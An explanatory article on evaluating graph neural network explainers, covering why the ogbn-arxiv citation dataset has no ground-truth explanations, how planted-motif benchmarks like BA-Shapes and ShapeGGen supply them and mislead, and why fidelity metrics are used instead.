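# Why real graph datasets such as ogbn-arxiv lack ground-truth explanations, and how fidelity metrics took their place

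## What a graph explanation is and what ogbn-arxiv contains

A graph neural network (GNN) is a machine-learning model that makes predictions about a graph, which is a set of items (the nodes) and the links between them (the edges). Molecules, social networks and bibliographies can all be represented as graphs. Kakkad, Jannu and colleagues (2023) cite drug design and fraud detection in *A Survey on Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* as areas where people act on a GNN's output and so want to know what it is based on. They can't tell from the output alone, because it results from a long series of calculations over many nodes at once.

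An explainer is a method that marks the parts of a graph that a trained GNN's prediction depends on. Checking those marks is difficult. Some researchers build artificial graphs around a planted motif, a small pattern that determines the right answer, and see whether the explainer finds it. ogbn-arxiv is a real citation network of computer-science papers and has no planted motif, so researchers who test explainers on it usually measure fidelity instead, which is how much the model's output changes when they delete the marked parts or keep only those parts.

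### Message passing in a small citation graph

Node classification assigns every node in a graph to one category from a fixed list. In a citation graph, the nodes are papers, an edge joins two papers when one cites the other, and the category might be a subject area. Each paper also has features, a list of numbers that describes it, based for instance on the words in its abstract.

A GNN combines the features with the links by message passing. Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues (2019), in *GNNExplainer*, break one layer of the model into three computations:

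$$m_{ij}^{l} = \mathrm{MSG}(h_i^{l-1}, h_j^{l-1}, r_{ij}), \qquad M_i^{l} = \mathrm{AGG}(\{m_{ij}^{l} : j \in N_i\}), \qquad h_i^{l} = \mathrm{UPDATE}(M_i^{l}, h_i^{l-1})$$

Here $h_i^{l}$ is the representation of node $i$ after layer $l$, a list of numbers that starts out as the node's features. $r_{ij}$ is the type of link between nodes $i$ and $j$, and $N_i$ is the set of node $i$'s neighbours. The model forms a message for each linked pair, pools the messages that arrive at each node, and combines the result with the node's previous representation. Architectures differ in how they carry out these three steps. The graph convolutional network (GCN), a common architecture, passes each neighbour's representation along unchanged, averages the messages at each node, and applies learned weights.

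Take five invented papers. Paper T is the one to classify. It cites A and B, A cites C, and C cites D. Each paper has a single feature, a score for how much of its vocabulary is typical of machine learning: 0.5 for T, 0.6 for A, 0.4 for B, 1.0 for C and 0 for D. The model ignores the direction of citations, and each layer replaces a paper's number with the plain average of its own number and its neighbours' numbers. (A real GNN would have learned weights at this point.)

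After one layer, T is still at 0.5, the average of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.4. A has risen to 0.7 because of its link to C, and B is at 0.45. The second layer averages again, which moves T to (0.5 + 0.7 + 0.45) / 3 = 0.55. If the model labels every paper above 0.5 as machine learning, T gets that label partly because of C, even though the two share no edge.

D had no influence on T because its number reaches C in the first layer and would need a third layer to reach T. The part of a graph that can affect a node's prediction is called that node's computation graph. In a GNN with $k$ layers, it consists of everything within $k$ steps of the node, also called the $k$-hop neighbourhood. Ying and colleagues observe that the computation graph and its features hold all the information a trained GNN uses for a prediction, so an explainer can ignore the rest of the graph.

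### What an explainer returns

The crudest way to explain T's category is to delete one edge at a time and run the model again.

| Edge deleted | T's final number | Change from 0.55 |
|---|---|---|
| T–A | 0.450 | −0.100 |
| A–C | 0.500 | −0.050 |
| T–B | 0.625 | +0.075 |
| C–D | 0.550 | 0 |

Each edge's change is its score. A mask replaces these scores with 1 for edges that count as important and 0 for the rest. If the mask selects T–A and A–C, those two edges form the explanation subgraph, and the model still classifies T as machine learning when given only that subgraph. Whether T–B belongs in the explanation is a matter of convention, because it has the second-largest effect on T but counts against the predicted category.

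The same idea applies to features and nodes. *Probing GNN Explainers* (Agarwal, Zitnik and Lakkaraju, 2021) defines an explanation as a mask over the node's features, a mask over edges, or both, and its experiments keep the top quarter of the features or edges. *Efficient GNN Explanation via Learning Removal-based Attribution* (Rong, Wang and colleagues, 2023) scores the neighbouring nodes instead.

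Deleting edges one at a time doesn't work when their importance depends on other edges. Ying and colleagues give the example of an edge that is important only if a second path exists to close a cycle. Testing every combination quickly becomes impractical because a graph with $M$ edges has $2^M$ candidate subgraphs, which is 16,384 for just 14 edges. Practical explainers therefore use shortcuts.

GNNExplainer, from Ying and colleagues, gives each edge a weight between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights until the GNN, run on the weighted graph, assigns high probability to the class being explained. A penalty keeps the selection small, and a second mask selects features in the same way. The method learns new masks for each prediction. PGExplainer, from *Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network* (Luo, Cheng and colleagues, 2020), instead trains one network on many predictions and uses it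 to score the edges around any node, including nodes it was not trained on. It does not score features. *Interpreting Graph Neural Networks for NLP With Differentiable Edge Masking* (Schlichtkrull, De Cao and Titov, 2020) presents GraphMASK, which trains a classifier to predict, for every edge in every layer, whether a learned constant can replace the message without changing the output. GraphMASK also shares its classifier across examples, because a search on a single example may find a smaller subgraph that gives the same output but does not reflect how the model produced it.

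GraphLIME, by Huang, Yamada and colleagues (2020), fits a simpler nonlinear model to the GNN's predictions in the neighbourhood of a node and returns the few features that best account for them, but no edges. Integrated Gradients is older than these methods. Sundararajan and colleagues introduced it for deep networks in general in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017). The survey *Explainable Deep Learning* (2020) defines a feature's relevance under this method as the integral of the gradient along a straight line from a neutral baseline input to the actual one. The gradient is the rate at which the output changes with that feature.

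All five are post-hoc methods, meaning they work on a model that has already been trained, but they do not all produce the same kind of explanation. GraphLIME produces a list of features, and PGExplainer produces a set of edges. Both could be right about the same prediction, but an answer key for one would be useless for checking the other.

### The ogbn-arxiv dataset

*Open Graph Benchmark* (Hu, Fey and colleagues, 2020) introduced ogbn-arxiv as one of 15 public datasets for comparing graph models under common rules. The "n" stands for node-level prediction. The nodes are the 169,343 computer-science papers on the preprint server arXiv that the Microsoft Academic Graph, a database of scholarly publications, had indexed. The 1,166,243 directed edges each run from a citing paper to a cited one. The project's web page, *Node Property Prediction*, gives the same counts.

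Every paper has 128 features. To make them, Hu and colleagues ran word2vec, a method that turns each word into a list of numbers based on the words that appear near it, on the text of the Microsoft Academic Graph. They then averaged the lists for all the words in a paper's title and abstract. Nobody can say what any single number in this average stands for. Huang and colleagues designed GraphLIME on the assumption that people can understand each feature, which is not true of ogbn-arxiv. The project provides the raw titles and abstracts separately, so a reader can look at the papers behind the numbers.

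The task is to predict a paper's primary subject area from 40 possibilities, among them cs.AI (artificial intelligence), cs.LG (machine learning) and cs.OS (operating systems). The papers' authors and arXiv's moderators assigned these areas by hand. Hu and colleagues divided the papers by date, in imitation of a moderator who has to sort new submissions with a model that learned from old ones:

| Part | Years | Share of papers |
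|---|---|---|
| Training | up to 2017 | 54% |
| Validation | 2018 | 18% |
| Test | 2019 onward | 28% |

The split by date makes the task somewhat harder. A GCN classified 71.7% of the test papers correctly with this split, compared with 73.5% when Hu and colleagues split the papers at random in the same proportions.

For these baselines they dropped the direction of the citations, as in the example of paper T. A plain neural network trained on the 128 features without the citations reached 55.5%. The GCN therefore gains about 16 percentage points from the citations, so the graph clearly contains something for an explainer to find.

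An explainer has to search a large computation graph. Papers in ogbn-arxiv have 13.7 neighbours on average, and the baseline GNNs had two or three layers. If every paper had the average number of neighbours and no two neighbourhoods overlapped, a computation graph would contain about 190 neighbouring papers with two layers and about 2,400 with three. Real neighbourhoods overlap and vary in size, so these are only order-of-magnitude estimates.

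### Class labels and importance labels

The ogbn-arxiv dataset contains the edges, the features, the three-way split and a subject area for each paper. The subject area is a class label, which researchers can use to count how many papers a model classified correctly.

Scoring an explainer the same way would require importance labels. An importance label records whether an edge, node or feature contributed to a prediction, and a full set of them for one prediction is a ground-truth explanation. For paper T, the labels would mark T–A and A–C, perhaps mark T–B with a negative sign, and leave C–D unmarked. ogbn-arxiv has a class label for each of its 169,343 nodes but no importance label for any node, edge or feature.

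Labeling each citation once as important or unimportant would not supply the missing ground truth. As Luo and colleagues point out, an edge can be important for the prediction at one node and irrelevant to the prediction at another. Importance also depends on the model. In the small example, A–C matters to T, but it would not matter in a single-layer model because C would be outside T's computation graph. Unlike a class label, which is the same for every model, an importance label applies to a particular prediction by a particular model.

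The class labels can't substitute for the missing explanation labels. The gap between 55.5% and 71.7% accuracy shows that citations help overall, but not which of the dozen or so citations around a given paper helped classify it, or whether any did. Rong and colleagues wanted to train an explainer to be faithful, and they name the absence of "ground-truth explanations" to supervise it as the main obstacle.

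### Plausibility and faithfulness

A computer scientist could read a paper and its neighbours and mark the citations that reveal its subject, but those marks would help measure an explanation's plausibility rather than its faithfulness. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its output. The paper is about language processing, but its terms apply equally well to graphs.

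Suppose paper B is a famous machine-learning textbook that scores only 0.4 because its abstract uses very general language. Removing the link to B raises T's number, so the citation of B is not why the model filed T under machine learning. Most readers would still find it a plausible explanation. Conversely, a GNN could rely on a quirk of the averaged word vectors that no specialist would name as a reason. An explanation that reported this quirk would be faithful but look like nonsense.

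Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a system trained on human-written reasons to explain a model's decisions. This training rewards text that resembles human reasons, but it doesn't guarantee that the text reflects how the model decided. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because people will act on it. Their follow-up, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), adds that an interpretation can be convincing whether or not the model's prediction was correct. On ogbn-arxiv, the GCN misclassified about 28% of the test papers. A faithful explanation of one of those errors should show what caused it. A reader who knows the paper's true subject may well find that explanation unconvincing, and an evaluation based on plausibility would then score it lower.

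To evaluate an explainer as an account of the model, researchers therefore have to assess its faithfulness. This is easy for paper T, because the model consists of a handful of averages that anyone can redo. The baseline GNNs on ogbn-arxiv keep 256 numbers per paper in their hidden layers, computed with learned weights, and the reasons for a prediction cannot be read directly from them. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis on language models, describes the general problem that the decision process is not directly observable, so researchers assess faithfulness through proxies, each with its own assumptions, and the results can differ between tasks or models.

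## How planted motifs supply importance labels, and where they mislead

Researchers can avoid relying on proxies by creating a dataset in which the reason for every class label is known. They pick a small pattern, make up a rule that ties class labels to it, and generate graphs that follow the rule. If a GNN trained on these graphs classifies new nodes correctly, it has presumably learned the rule, and the edges of the pattern can serve as importance labels.

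Ying and colleagues tested GNNExplainer on graphs with planted motifs in 2019. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023), a review of explanation methods, reports that PGExplainer, PGMExplainer and SubgraphX were later tested on the same datasets or close variants.

### Building BA-Shapes

The best known of these datasets is BA-Shapes. Ying and colleagues build it in four steps:

1. They generate a base graph of 300 nodes with the Barabási–Albert method (the "BA" in the name), which adds nodes one at a time and tends to link each new node to nodes that already have many links.
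2. They attach 80 "houses" to randomly selected base nodes. A house is a five-node motif, a square with a triangle on top.
3. They add random edges as noise, one for every ten nodes.
4. They give each node one of four classes, depending on whether it is at the top of a house, in the middle, at the bottom, or not in a house at all.

The finished graph has 700 nodes: 80 tops, 160 middles, 160 bottoms and 300 that belong to no house. The nodes have no useful features, so a GNN can tell the classes apart only by the links.

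For a node in a house, the answer key marks the six edges of that house as important and every other edge as unimportant. The key covers only the 400 house nodes. The other 300 are in the fourth class because they are not part of a house, so they have no pattern for an explainer to mark.

Tree-Cycles is built the same way, with an eight-level binary tree as the base graph and 80 six-node cycles as the motifs. Tree-Grid uses three-by-three grids instead of cycles. Luo and colleagues added BA-2Motifs, in which the GNN has to classify whole graphs by which motif each contains, a house or a five-node cycle.

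### Scoring an explainer on one house

Suppose a three-layer GNN has correctly classified the left middle node of a house. The house hangs on the base graph by its left bottom node, and the base node at the other end of that link has three more neighbors. The computation graph of the left middle node then contains ten edges. An explainer has given them these invented scores:

| Edge | Part of the house? | Score |
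|---|---|---|
| Top – left middle | yes | 0.95 |
| Top – right middle | yes | 0.90 |
| Left middle – right middle | yes | 0.85 |
| Left middle – left bottom | yes | 0.80 |
| Right middle – right bottom | yes | 0.60 |
| Left bottom – right bottom | yes | 0.30 |
| Left bottom – base node | no | 0.70 |
| Base node – its three other neighbors | no | 0.40, 0.20, 0.10 |

Ying and colleagues treat the comparison as a classification problem, with the answer key as the true edge labels and the explainer's scores as the predictions. They need a cut-off to turn each score into a yes or no. For the synthetic datasets, they keep as many edges as the planted motif contains, which here means the six with the highest scores. Five of those belong to the house, and the sixth links it to the base graph. The explainer misses the house edge between the two bottom nodes. It therefore classifies eight of the ten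 edges correctly, for an accuracy of 80%.

Many papers report the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, also written AUROC) instead, because it doesn't depend on a cut-off. If $P$ is the set of house edges, $N$ the set of other edges and $s$ an edge's score, then

$$\mathrm{AUC} = \frac{1}{|P|\,|N|} \sum_{p \in P} \sum_{n \in N} \left( \mathbb{1}[s_p > s_n] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{1}[s_p = s_n] \right)$$

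The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen house edge has a higher score than a randomly chosen other edge, with ties counting as half. The example has 6 house edges and 4 other edges, which makes 24 pairs. The top four house edges outscore all four other edges, which accounts for 16 pairs. The house edge with 0.60 outscores three, and the one with 0.30 outscores two, so the AUC is 21/24, or 0.875. Random scores would give 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

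Ying and colleagues reported that GNNExplainer's explanation accuracy exceeded that of the alternatives by 17.1% on average and by up to 43.0% on Tree-Grid. The alternatives were a plain gradient method and the attention weights from a GNN that learns them, since no other explainer designed for GNNs existed yet. A year later, Luo and colleagues reported that PGExplainer improved on the best earlier AUC by up to 24.7% in graph classification. These results helped to establish both methods, but they're mostly of historical interest now because later work has questioned the planted-motif labels used to score them.

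### Whether the model follows the planted rule

The planted motif labels describe the rule that generated the data, but an explainer is supposed to describe the rule that the trained model uses. Scoring the explainer against these labels makes sense only if the two rules are the same.

Researchers rarely state this assumption explicitly. *Towards Faithful and Consistent Explanations for Graph Neural Networks* (2022) does, justifying AUC scores on the grounds that a "well-trained target GNN should follow those predefined explanations". *BAGEL* (2022), a benchmark for explainers, cautions, however, that it isn't always clear whether the model used the ground truth in its decision.

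To test the assumption, Fontanesi, Micheli and Podda (2024), in *XAI and Bias of Deep Graph Networks*, trained three kinds of GNN on four synthetic datasets, including BA-2Motifs. Two, GIN and GC, were convolutional, with a separate trained layer for each round of message passing. The third, a graph echo state network (GESN), repeated one untrained layer. All three models classified every graph correctly in the training, validation and test sets.

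Yet the explanations did not match the planted motifs equally well. Fontanesi and colleagues traced the differences to a shortcut. A house has six edges and a five-node cycle has five, so nodes in graphs with a house have slightly more edges on average. In BA-2Motifs, the average is exactly 2 for every graph with a cycle and 2.08 for every graph with a house. A model can reach perfect accuracy from this average alone, without recognizing a house. Two of the other three datasets have a similar shortcut.

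They then wrote a second answer key, this one for the shortcut. It marks the nodes with more than three links, because those nodes raise the average. The table gives the AUC of two explainers on BA-2Motifs against both keys. CAM, the second explainer, expresses the model's output as a sum of contributions from individual nodes.

| Model | Explainer | AUC against the planted motif | AUC against the shortcut |
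|---|---|---|---|
| GESN | Integrated Gradients | 0.776 | 1.000 |
| GESN | CAM | 0.769 | 1.000 |
| GIN | Integrated Gradients | 1.000 | 0.412 |
| GIN | CAM | 0.911 | 0.812 |
| GC | Integrated Gradients | 0.893 | 0.958 |
| GC | CAM | 0.843 | 0.965 |

Integrated Gradients appears to work perfectly on GIN and rather poorly on GESN if we score it only against the planted labels. Scores against the second set of labels suggest that it worked on both, and that GESN had learned to count links.

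This argument is partly circular, because Fontanesi and colleagues infer what a model learned from the same explainers whose scores they question. The inference still looks solid for GESN, since two explainers that work differently both match the shortcut perfectly. The fourth dataset is a useful control because its two classes differ in the color of a house but have the same range of average degrees, so the shortcut isn't available. Both explainers scored at least 0.947 on it for all three models. The evidence on GC is weaker. Fontanesi and colleagues count it among the models that prefer the planted rule, but its explanations on BA-2Motifs match the shortcut better.

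Conversely, an explainer can score well by marking a motif that the model ignores. Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful and Consistent Graph Neural Network Explanations with Rationale Alignment*, built the MixMotif dataset to check for this. They can vary how strongly each type of motif correlates with a particular type of base graph. The GNN has to use the motif when the two are unrelated, but it can learn to use the base graph instead when they are correlated.

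Zhao and colleagues trained one GNN on unbiased data and another on biased data. PGExplainer produced similar explanations for both, mostly marking the motif even for the biased model. Nobody knows the exact ground truth for that model, but a good explanation should have exposed the bias. Scoring against the planted motif would have rewarded PGExplainer for missing the bias. Zhao and colleagues were promoting a competing method that does better on this test, so they had an interest in the result. Even so, the test can detect a kind of failure that BA-Shapes cannot.

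### Five pitfalls

*When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong* (Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer, 2021) is the most influential critique of these benchmarks. It identifies five pitfalls, which *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* summarizes. Each can make an explainer's score wrong even though the ground-truth labels correctly describe how the data was made.

#### Bias terms

In a task with two motifs, a GNN may learn to recognize only one of them and predict the other class by default, using a bias term, which is a constant the model adds whatever the input is. No part of the graph then accounts for the default prediction, so no explainer can find the second motif by studying the model.

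In *DT+GNN*, Müller, Faber, Martinkus and colleagues (2022) train a GNN and then replace its internal networks with small decision trees. A person can read the model's rule directly from the trees, without an explainer. On BA-2Motifs, the model predicts a house if at least five nodes are in a state that stands for "part of a house", and a cycle otherwise. It classifies essentially every graph correctly, even though it has no representation of a cycle.

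The importance scores cover the whole house in graphs with a house motif, but in graphs with a cycle, only one node of the cycle gets a high score. The second explanation is bad when judged against the planted labels, but the model doesn't use the cycle.

#### Redundant evidence

A motif often contains more information than a model needs, so the model may use only part of it. A faithful explanation will then leave out the rest.

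Müller and colleagues show that a model can identify cycle nodes in Tree-Cycles without using the whole cycle. In a balanced binary tree, the leaves have one link, the root has two, and all other nodes have three. Most nodes in an attached cycle also have two, so their model classifies a node as part of a cycle if it has neighbors with two links. It makes this decision after two layers, which reach only four of the cycle's six edges, but the ground-truth explanation includes all six.

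The house in BA-Shapes could raise the same problem, because a model might need only its triangle or its square to recognize a node. If the GNN in the ten-edge example recognizes the left middle node by its triangle alone, an explanation that scores the triangle's three edges 1 and all other edges 0 is completely faithful, but its AUC against the whole house is only 0.75. If the model uses the square, a perfect explanation gets 0.83. The invented explainer from the table got a higher AUC, 0.875, even though it wrongly selected the link to the base graph.

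*GNNInterpreter* (2022) describes the pitfall as non-unique ground truth, where comparing a method's explanation with only one of several valid explanations makes the method look weaker than it is. GNNInterpreter generates a typical pattern for a whole class instead of explaining single predictions. Its developers don't use planted motifs to evaluate it, because nobody knows which pattern the GNN has learned for each class.

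#### Trivial explanations

A planted motif usually surrounds the node whose class it determines, so an explainer can score well by marking whatever is near that node, without using the model.

In the ten-edge example, scoring edges by their distance from the left middle node (3 for edges that touch it, 2 for edges one step farther out, and 1 for the rest) gives an AUC of 0.94. That is higher than the invented explainer's AUC and much higher than the AUC of the faithful explanation of a model that uses the triangle.

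Amara and colleagues, who developed the *GraphFramEx* framework for evaluating explainers (2022), compared specialized methods with simple baselines such as PageRank, which ranks nodes by how well connected they are. The baselines almost always won on the original synthetic datasets, according to *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* A high AUC on BA-Shapes is therefore weak evidence that an explainer has learned anything about the GNN.

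#### Weak models

If a GNN classifies poorly, it hasn't learned the planted rule, so an explainer's low score may be due to the model. For example, a GNN might distinguish house nodes from base nodes but only guess whether a house node is at the top or in the middle. If an explainer finds no reason for that guess, that isn't an error in the explainer.

This is the easiest of the five pitfalls to rule out, since researchers can report the model's accuracy. Müller and colleagues, for instance, measured 97% for a standard GNN on BA-Shapes. High accuracy is necessary for the comparison but not sufficient, because models have classified BA-2Motifs perfectly by counting links.

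#### Misaligned architectures

Some GNNs have to use parts of the graph that are unrelated to the planted rule. A GCN averages over all of a node's neighbors, so the link between the motif's bottom-left node and the base graph changes the average even if the base node is irrelevant to the class. An explainer that gives this link some importance may be describing the calculation correctly, but this counts as a mistake under the planted labels.

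### Benchmarks designed around the pitfalls

Faber and colleagues still recommended synthetic datasets, but with better-designed rules, because they also distrusted tests that delete parts of a real graph. They built three such datasets, which are called infection, community and saturation in the code for *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong*. Saturation is the negative-evidence experiment.

In the infection benchmark, some nodes of a random graph are infected, and each node's class depends on its distance from an infected node. The ground-truth explanation for a node is the shortest path to the infected node. This path is harder to guess than a house motif because most edges near the node are not on it. *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients* (2025) reuses the benchmark but leaves out nodes with more than one valid path, which avoids the problem of redundant evidence.

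The negative-evidence benchmark contains links that count against the predicted class, like the link between papers T and B in the small citation graph. A good explainer should distinguish these links from those that support the prediction and from those that don't matter. *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients* shows that GNNExplainer gives negative evidence a weight of zero, the same as irrelevant evidence, so it can't tell the two apart. When there are only two classes, a workaround is to run GNNExplainer again with the opposite class as its target, which makes it keep the negative evidence and drop the positive.

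BA-Shapes would never have revealed this limitation, because its answer key has only two categories, important and unimportant.

Faber and colleagues tested several gradient-based methods, GNNExplainer and PGMExplainer on the three benchmarks. None of them did well on all three, according to *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*

### ShapeGGen and the GraphXAI library

Three fixed benchmarks can't show how well an explainer works on different kinds of graphs. Agarwal, Queen and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating explainability for graph neural networks*, therefore introduced ShapeGGen, which generates new datasets with ground-truth explanations. Users can set the size of the graph, the distribution of links, the size of the planted motif, the share of informative features and the degree of homophily (the tendency of linked nodes to share a class). ShapeGGen is part of GraphXAI, a software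 library that also includes explainers, models and evaluation metrics.

Agarwal and colleagues designed ShapeGGen to avoid redundant explanations, weak models and trivially correct answers. For datasets that do have several valid explanations, as some molecular datasets do, they changed the accuracy score. It uses the Jaccard index, which divides the number of correctly marked items by the number of items that the explainer, the answer key or both have marked:

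$$\mathrm{JAC}(M^g, M^p) = \frac{TP}{TP + FP + FN}$$

$M^g$ is the ground-truth mask and $M^p$ is the explainer's. $TP$ counts the items in both masks, $FP$ those only in the explainer's, and $FN$ those only in the ground truth. In the ten-edge example, the six selected edges give 5 / (5 + 1 + 1), or about 0.71. Unlike ordinary accuracy, the index does not count the many edges that are in neither mask.

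If $\zeta$ is the set of all valid explanations, the final score, called graph explanation accuracy, is the best match with any of them:

$$\mathrm{GEA}(\zeta, M^p) = \max_{M^g \in \zeta} \mathrm{JAC}(M^g, M^p)$$

An explainer that marks only the triangle would score 0.5 if the whole house were the only valid answer, and 1 if the triangle were also listed as valid. Listing additional valid answers helps only with explanations that the dataset's creator has thought of. No one had listed the link-counting shortcut in BA-2Motifs when Luo and colleagues released the dataset.

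#### Findings on eight explainers

Agarwal and colleagues tested eight explainers on three-layer GNNs, using random masks as a reference. Four of the explainers use gradients (plain gradients, GradCAM, guided backpropagation and Integrated Gradients). GNNExplainer, PGExplainer and SubgraphX vary the input, and PGMExplainer fits a simpler probabilistic model. Each explanation kept the top 25% of the nodes, edges or features.

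Besides accuracy, they measured unfaithfulness, a score between 0 and 1 that doesn't require ground-truth explanations. It increases with the difference between the model's original output and its output when given only the original values of the marked parts.

No explainer did well on everything. SubgraphX, which searches candidate subgraphs and estimates how much each contributes to the prediction, performed best on average across the ShapeGGen datasets for node classification. Its explanations were 146% more accurate and 65% less unfaithful than those of the other methods. GradCAM came second in accuracy and plain gradients second in faithfulness. PGExplainer's explanations changed the least after tiny changes to the graph.

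The generator made it possible to vary one property of the data at a time:

| Property | Result |
|---|---|
| Size of the planted explanation | Explanations were 60% less unfaithful for triangles than for houses |
| Homophily | Explanations were 56% more faithful when the planted explanations were homophilic |
| Informative features | Unfaithfulness tended to rise as the share of informative features fell, though the differences were small |
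| Dependence on a protected attribute | When the researchers changed the attribute, most explanations changed if it had no influence on the class and stayed similar if it did, the reverse of what they should do |

Agarwal and colleagues emphasize that average unfaithfulness across the eight methods was about 0.75 on large planted explanations. Part of the gap between triangles and houses may come from the experimental setup, because a large motif is harder than a small one to fit into an explanation limited to 25% of the nodes.

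Feature explanations did worst. Plain gradients had the best faithfulness score of any method, but only by 0.001 over a random selection. Tests on BA-Shapes could not have revealed this problem because its nodes have no useful features to explain.

The results on size, homophily and features all use the unfaithfulness score, which measures how the model's output changes when its input is reduced. The score doesn't use the planted answer key. So even researchers who had answer keys for every graph relied on a form of fidelity for several of their main conclusions.

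ShapeGGen also can't guarantee that a trained model follows the planted rule. Agarwal and colleagues note that a GNN may use an entirely different rationale even when the data has a unique explanation, and they treat this mainly as a problem of weak predictors. The models that solved BA-2Motifs by counting links were not weak predictors, and only a second set of ground-truth explanations revealed that they used this shortcut.

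Architecture matters for the same reason. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* describes a comparison by Longa and colleagues, who also designed synthetic datasets with Faber's criticisms in mind. Explainers that worked well on some GNN architectures failed on others, and the best explainer varied by dataset. When the planted motif is the only answer key, it's hard to tell whether an explainer failed or correctly showed that the model had learned something other than the motif.

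## Why no such labels can be written for ogbn-arxiv

ogbn-arxiv has no planted motif, so someone would have to write its importance labels after the fact. Six problems get in the way. One of them, the number of judgments that annotators would have to make, is a matter of cost, and a large enough budget or a small enough sample would solve it. The other five are matters of principle, although researchers can work around some of them.

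### No rule connects the citations to the subjects

Each node in BA-Shapes gets its class from a rule written for the dataset, so the rule also gives the correct explanation for that class. In ogbn-arxiv, an author chooses a paper's subject area based on its topic, without deriving it from the reference list.

A paper's citations tend to match its subject mainly because both depend on the paper's content. A paper on image recognition cites other papers on image recognition, and its author files it under computer vision. But the same paper may also cite the source of its data, a statistics textbook, an optimization algorithm, a rival method and an article whose claims it disputes. Rong and colleagues call it common sense that papers linked by a citation are likely to share a subject area. This tendency doesn't establish whether any particular citation matters.

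A paper gets its category around the time its author submits it, before most of the papers that cite it exist, so those later citations can't have influenced the category. The baseline GNNs on ogbn-arxiv ignore the direction of citations, so a paper's computation graph still includes papers that cited it years later, and these links may well help a GNN predict the category.

More annotators wouldn't help, because ogbn-arxiv has no rule for them to recover. Even if it had one, the labels would describe how the data came about, which may not be how a GNN classifies it. On BA-2Motifs, models classified every graph correctly by counting links, without using the rule that generated the data.

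### The labels would have to describe a trained model

An importance label records what a particular model relied on, so whoever writes it has to know how that model works. *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2022) points out that this is circular, since people who already knew how a model reasons wouldn't need to explain it. *ZORRO* (Funke, Khosla and colleagues, 2021) likens collecting the ground truth to "asking the trained model what it was thinking about", which it calls impossible and therefore a dilemma with no clear solution.

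Their experiments suggest how much ground-truth explanations would vary from model to model. Zorro, the explainer they developed, selects nodes and features one at a time. To test a selection, it replaces everything outside it with random values from the dataset, runs the GNN, and repeats this 100 times. It stops when the predicted class stays the same in a chosen share of the runs, such as 98%.

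Funke and colleagues ran Zorro on 300 random papers from each of three small citation networks, and on four kinds of GNN. They report the size of the explanations as an entropy, which converts to a typical number of papers and features. These are the results for Cora, a network of 2,708 papers with 1,433 features each:

| Model | Test accuracy | Papers in a typical explanation | Features in a typical explanation |
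|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 79.4% | 5 | 15 |
| GAT | 79.1% | 5 | 22 |
| APPNP | 79.9% | 4 | 24 |
| GIN | 67.9% | 9 | 77 |

The GCN, GAT and APPNP are almost equally accurate, yet Zorro needs about 60% more features to preserve an APPNP prediction than a GCN prediction. For the GIN, a much weaker model, it needs about five times as many as for the GCN. These counts come from an explainer rather than from direct observation of what the models use, but they still make it unlikely that a single set of labels could be right for all four.

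The labels could also change when someone trains the same architecture again. Training starts from random weights, which are determined by a number called the seed. Under Open Graph Benchmark's leaderboard rules, participants either leave the seeds unfixed or use seeds 0 to 9, so a single entry usually represents several trained models. The baseline GCN's test accuracy has a standard deviation of 0.29 percentage points over ten runs. Two runs that differ by that much must produce different predictions for at least about 140 test papers, and they could reach the same prediction in different ways for many others.

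Labels fixed in advance can't reflect such changes. Funke and colleagues showed this on a synthetic graph with planted houses by saving a GCN at several stages of training and running the explainers on each version. They measured precision, the share of nodes marked by an explainer that belong to the house. Plain gradients had a precision of 0.94 while the GCN still had its random starting weights, and 0.87 at the end of training. After 200 rounds, Zorro's precision against the planted labels was already 0.92, even though the GCN had not learned to recognize a house and had yet to classify a single house node correctly.

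### Some predictions are wrong

A person who labels citations will mark the ones that support a paper's true subject. When the model predicts a different subject, those marks explain an output it didn't produce. Suppose the true subject of paper T, from the small citation graph, were databases. An annotator might mark the citation of B, a database paper, as the evidence. But the model put T under machine learning because of A and C, and the link to B worked against that prediction.

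Such errors are common. Two websites that collect published results list accuracies of around 78% for the best models on ogbn-arxiv. OpenCodePapers lists 77.48% test accuracy for SimTeG+TAPE+GraphSAGE, and Wizwand's *node classification* page listed 78.03% for TAPE + SimTeG in June 2026. SimTeG and TAPE both use language models to compute a paper's features from its text. The test set contains about 47,000 papers, so a model with 78% accuracy misclassifies more than 10,000 of them. The baseline GCN, at 71.7%, misclassifies more than 13,000, as well as about 21% of its training papers.

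Even if researchers leave out the errors and label only the correct predictions, it isn't obvious what to mark. The GCN scored 71.7% and the network that ignores citations scored 55.5%, so the GCN was right and the other network wrong on at least 16 of every 100 test papers. Both may have been right on most of the other papers that the GCN classified correctly. If the text alone is enough to classify a paper, an answer key might not need to mark any citations, but the GCN could still have used them.

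A model can also misclassify a paper without relying on the wrong citations. Funke and colleagues looked at misclassified papers in PubMed, a network of medical papers, and checked the labels of the neighbors that Zorro had selected. In some cases, the selected neighbors had the same true subject as the paper, but the model had assigned them a different subject from the paper's. In others, with GIN and APPNP, the model had assigned the same wrong subject to the paper and those neighbors. In the second situation, an annotator who marked the papers with a matching subject would have picked exactly the right ones, but for the wrong reason.

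### Many sets of citations can be enough

Homophily helps a GNN classify papers, but it also gives the model more evidence than it needs.

Suppose that a model predicts class $c$ for a paper if at least three neighbors of class $c$ remain in the graph, and that the paper has eight such neighbors. Any three of them are sufficient for the prediction, and no two are. The number of minimal sufficient sets is

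$$\binom{8}{3} = 56.$$

To change the prediction, someone has to delete enough links to leave only two neighbors of class $c$, so six links have to go. The number of minimal sets whose removal changes the prediction is

$$\binom{8}{6} = 28.$$

Deleting any one link leaves seven, and the model still predicts $c$. The one-at-a-time test that worked for paper T would therefore give every link a score of zero, as if the citations didn't matter, even though the prediction depends only on them.

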